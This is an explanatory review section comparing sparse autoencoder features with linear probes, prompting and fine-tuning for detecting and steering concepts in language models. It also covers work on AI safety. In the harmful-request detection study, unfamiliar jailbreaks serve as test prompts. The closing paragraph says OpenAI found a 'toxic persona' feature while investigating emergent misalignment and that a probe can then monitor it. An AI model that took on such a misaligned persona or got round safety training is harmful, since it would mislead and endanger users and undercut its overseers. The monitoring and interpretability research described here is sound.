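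If toxicity split perfectly into three features, each covering a different third of toxic comments, the best single feature would have an AUC of only 0.67, while the three together would have an AUC of 1. A low score for one feature may therefore only mean that the concept has split, but splitting would not explain a low score for a large group of features.

### Detection with few or unreliable labels

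In the broadest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested groups of SAE features on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they took Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token, selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on those features. They compared this classifier with five methods that work directly on the activations, including an ordinary linear probe and a small neural network.

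Trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test result will make SAEs look good by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score for each task, as a practitioner would, and only then looked at the test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance.

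SAEs gave no meaningful average gain with any number of examples from 2 to 1,024, or with any share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. They had seemed more likely to help when labels are scarce, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features is less able to learn accidental patterns. When the researchers flipped some of the training labels at random, an SAE probe did worse on average than the linear probe.

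Splitting is unlikely to be the main reason, since an SAE probe could combine up to 128 features. Larger groups of features did better than smaller ones, and SAEs with a higher L0 did better than sparser ones. SAE width made little difference.

Trenton Bricken and others had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. They used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text instead of its strength at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 tasks, SAE probes beat the rival methods 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. However, the rival methods still used only the last token. When they too could use every token, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and colleagues write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results repeatedly "initially tricked" them, and that the advantage disappeared when they looked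 harder for a strong baseline.

### Data unlike the training examples

A probe that has learned the right concept should still work when the wording changes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight tasks, and SAE probes often generalised worse than the linear probe. One task was to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that its response depended on the language.

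In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to moderation, detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safety training) and harmless requests that quote a harmful one but ask, for example, only for synonyms of its key words.

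The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together fit it and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the new kinds of prompt. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Splitting could explain why single features failed, but it can't explain all of the gap, as another of their experiments shows. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. If w is the probe's direction, its reading of the reconstruction ĥ = Dz + c is

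w·ĥ = z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + w·c

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the decoder directions. This probe adds up contributions from every active feature, so it can use all the pieces of a split concept, however many there are. It still did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the original activation. Some of the information that the better probe relied on must therefore be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

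Smith and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model has no concept of harmful intent, and that the linear probe assembles one from many other concepts. But *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that SAE probes also do badly on artificial data in which every concept is a direction by design, so the problem doesn't arise only when the model lacks the concept.

### One feature for each concept

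Single features face a harder test in Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features, so each one already had a feature that supposedly matched it. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and every method that needs labels received 144 examples. These are the averages over the four layers:

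| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

(ReFT-r1 is the benchmark team's own method, which trains one direction to detect and steer at the same time. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.)

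The feature with the matching description was a poor detector, but splitting can't be the main reason, because another single feature from the same SAE usually did much better. By the formula above, an AUC of 0.695 corresponds to catching 39% of the examples, and 0.917 to catching 83%. Most of the difference therefore comes from relying on the published descriptions. Even 0.917 isn't very impressive, since counting words scored 0.914. Many of the concepts evidently had a typical vocabulary, so the test is little evidence of how well features detect insults that avoid the usual words.

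For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. A fluent answer that ignores the concept therefore scores nothing, and neither does a stream of repeated words. Prompting won easily. SAE features did worse than a difference of averages, and choosing them with labels didn't help.

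It may seem odd that the linear probe was one of the best detectors and one of the worst ways to steer. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that an activation has two numbers. A concept adds 1 to the first number, and an unrelated property adds the same varying amount to both. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the unrelated property and reads the concept perfectly. Its direction is (1, −1), but

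(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1)

so steering along it adds two units of the concept and removes one unit of the unrelated property. If that property is equally common with and without the concept, the difference of averages is (1, 0), which changes the concept alone. For a similar reason, researchers normally steer with an SAE feature's decoder direction and not with its encoder weights.

### Input features and output features

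Wu and colleagues may have steered with the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular tokens. An input feature isn't necessarily an output feature, or vice versa.

To tell them apart, they first list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they greatly amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked token from the list among the model's predictions for the next word. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, the output score is the increase in

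(1 − r/V) × p

One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Input features were most common in the first half of the model and output features in the last third, and few features scored highly on both.

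Filtering by output score improved the results on Gemma-2-9B:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features in the original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features as rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of the gain was present before they applied the filter, especially in layer 31. They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher starting point. The filter also removes every concept whose feature scores badly, while the averages for LoRA and prompting include all the concepts. A developer who wants to suppress threats can't switch to another concept because it is easier to steer.

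Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead found good features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired, compared this with the tags, and kept the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and tag. On several forums, single features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though prompting was better.

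The comparison with LoRA is rough because the LoRA score came from a different list of concepts. Prompting also did better on the new list, so the new concepts may have been easier. Jørgensen and Hansen included a minimum output score in their selection, but dropping it made little difference. The two replies therefore disagree about why the original SAE results were so poor. One attributes them to features that have little effect on the output, and the other to inaccurate descriptions.

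Both replies also left out concepts without a good feature. When Wu and colleagues kept their list of concepts fixed and used labels to find the best detector for each, steering didn't improve. These studies show that some single SAE features steer well, but they don't show that a developer will find one for the concept she needs. Cirillo and colleagues point out that the dictionary may not contain that concept.

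### Steering with a group

Groups of features compare better with the simple directions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tests four ways of choosing a group, with and without adding features whose decoder directions are similar to the chosen ones. These are the success rates for making a model's text less toxic:

| | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
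| No steering | 63% | 63% |
| Difference of averages | 68% | 71% |
| Linear probe | 71% | 63% |
| Groups of SAE features | 72–81% | 71–74% |
| The same groups with similar features added | 74–85% | 73–75% |

Every group changed sentiment better than the difference of averages did, and most also beat the linear probe. On a third task, about conflicting knowledge, the difference of averages slightly beat every group on Gemma.

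The group's direction is roughly a difference of averages that leaves out most of the dictionary's features. Its advantage may therefore come from removing directions that differ between the two sets of texts for irrelevant reasons. Adding similar features helps, which is consistent with the idea that splitting had spread the concept across several features. But some of the benefit may come from steering more strongly, as may also be true of summing toxicity features.

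The chosen features don't correspond neatly to kinds of toxicity either. Of the five that one method ranked highest on Gemma, only two have descriptions that mention anger or vulgarity, and another is described as being about medical test results. The study also doesn't compare the groups of features with prompting or fine-tuning, the strongest methods in Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

### Better reconstruction and wider dictionaries

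If SAEs lose to simple methods because they are still imperfect, better SAEs should narrow the gap. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) scored SAEs of seven designs on eight measures to see which improvements matter in practice. Some measures test reconstruction, while others are closer to practical tasks, such as stopping a profession classifier from using gender as a shortcut.

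Better reconstruction didn't reliably lead to better scores on the practical tasks. At low L0, BatchTopK SAEs preserved the model's predictions best. Matryoshka SAEs preserved them less well but scored highest on most tests of whether features match and separate concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used artificial data to show how this can happen. One type of SAE improved its reconstruction by using the noise from overlapping directions, without learning the true features.

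Making the SAEs wider generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability scores, but in most designs it also increased absorption and made the gender shortcut harder to remove. The exception was Matryoshka SAEs, which generally removed the shortcut better as they got wider.

The shortcut test normally ablates 20 features, which lowers the score of an SAE that splits a concept into more than that. If gender were spread evenly over 60 features, two thirds of it would remain. Splitting matters less for steering, because a strong push along a few features can change the output even if the others are untouched. But wider dictionaries still did worse when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of ablated features, so the limit of 20 doesn't fully explain the result. They suspect splitting or absorption but haven't isolated the cause. They also trained every SAE on the same amount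 of data, which may have left the widest ones less fully trained.

Newer designs haven't clearly improved detection. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight versions released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that wasn't statistically significant. Karvonen and colleagues note that simpler methods still beat SAEs on several tasks in their benchmark.

### Distinctions that nobody labeled

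All of these comparisons start with a concept someone has already named, which is where probes are strongest. But researchers can use an SAE's features before they know what to look for, and some of the better SAE results have come from using them this way.

Smith and colleagues noticed from their SAE probes that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. A probe could have used these cues without learning anything about harm, so the researchers removed them. This also helped the linear probe, so its advantage over SAEs is slightly less clear-cut.

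Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar cue in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. However, the linear probe would have revealed this too, since it also responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on ordinary text.

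They also found labeling errors in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A feature that seemed to fire on bad grammar repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and a majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. The linear probe could also find these sentences. On the mislabeled examples, the single feature was more accurate than the linear probe, probably because it was not flexible enough to fit the wrong labels. The two had about the same overall accuracy, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labeled sentences.

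An SAE can also split a label that people already use. In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the features in image generators that most affected the apparent gender of the people in the pictures. Some of these features controlled narrower characteristics, such as hairstyle. A classifier that only distinguishes men from women would not have revealed this.

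Researchers disagree about how much these discoveries are worth. In an online exchange about the DeepMind results, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the probing experiments weren't a fair test of SAEs, because even a perfect SAE might not make probes generalise better. A member of the DeepMind team replied that such a large gap still suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, and that SAEs had so far been most useful for discovery and generating hypotheses.

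Marks thinks SAEs are mostly valuable in a different situation, where someone knows about an unwanted concept but has no data that isolates it. In the profession task, a person can read the descriptions of the features a classifier uses and remove those about gender, without any examples labeled by gender. Marks concedes that the task was easier than it had seemed, because deleting gendered words from the text also works well. He also mentions an auditing exercise in which a simple search of the training data by meaning was competitive with SAEs, though auditors can only use this method if they can see the training data.

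The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs in 2025 but kept them as a tool for investigating puzzling behavior. OpenAI's researchers used an SAE for this purpose when they investigated emergent misalignment and found the "toxic persona" feature. They could not have trained a probe for that persona beforehand because nobody had labeled examples of it. Once researchers find such a feature with an SAE, a developer can collect examples of the behavior and train a linear probe to monitor it.
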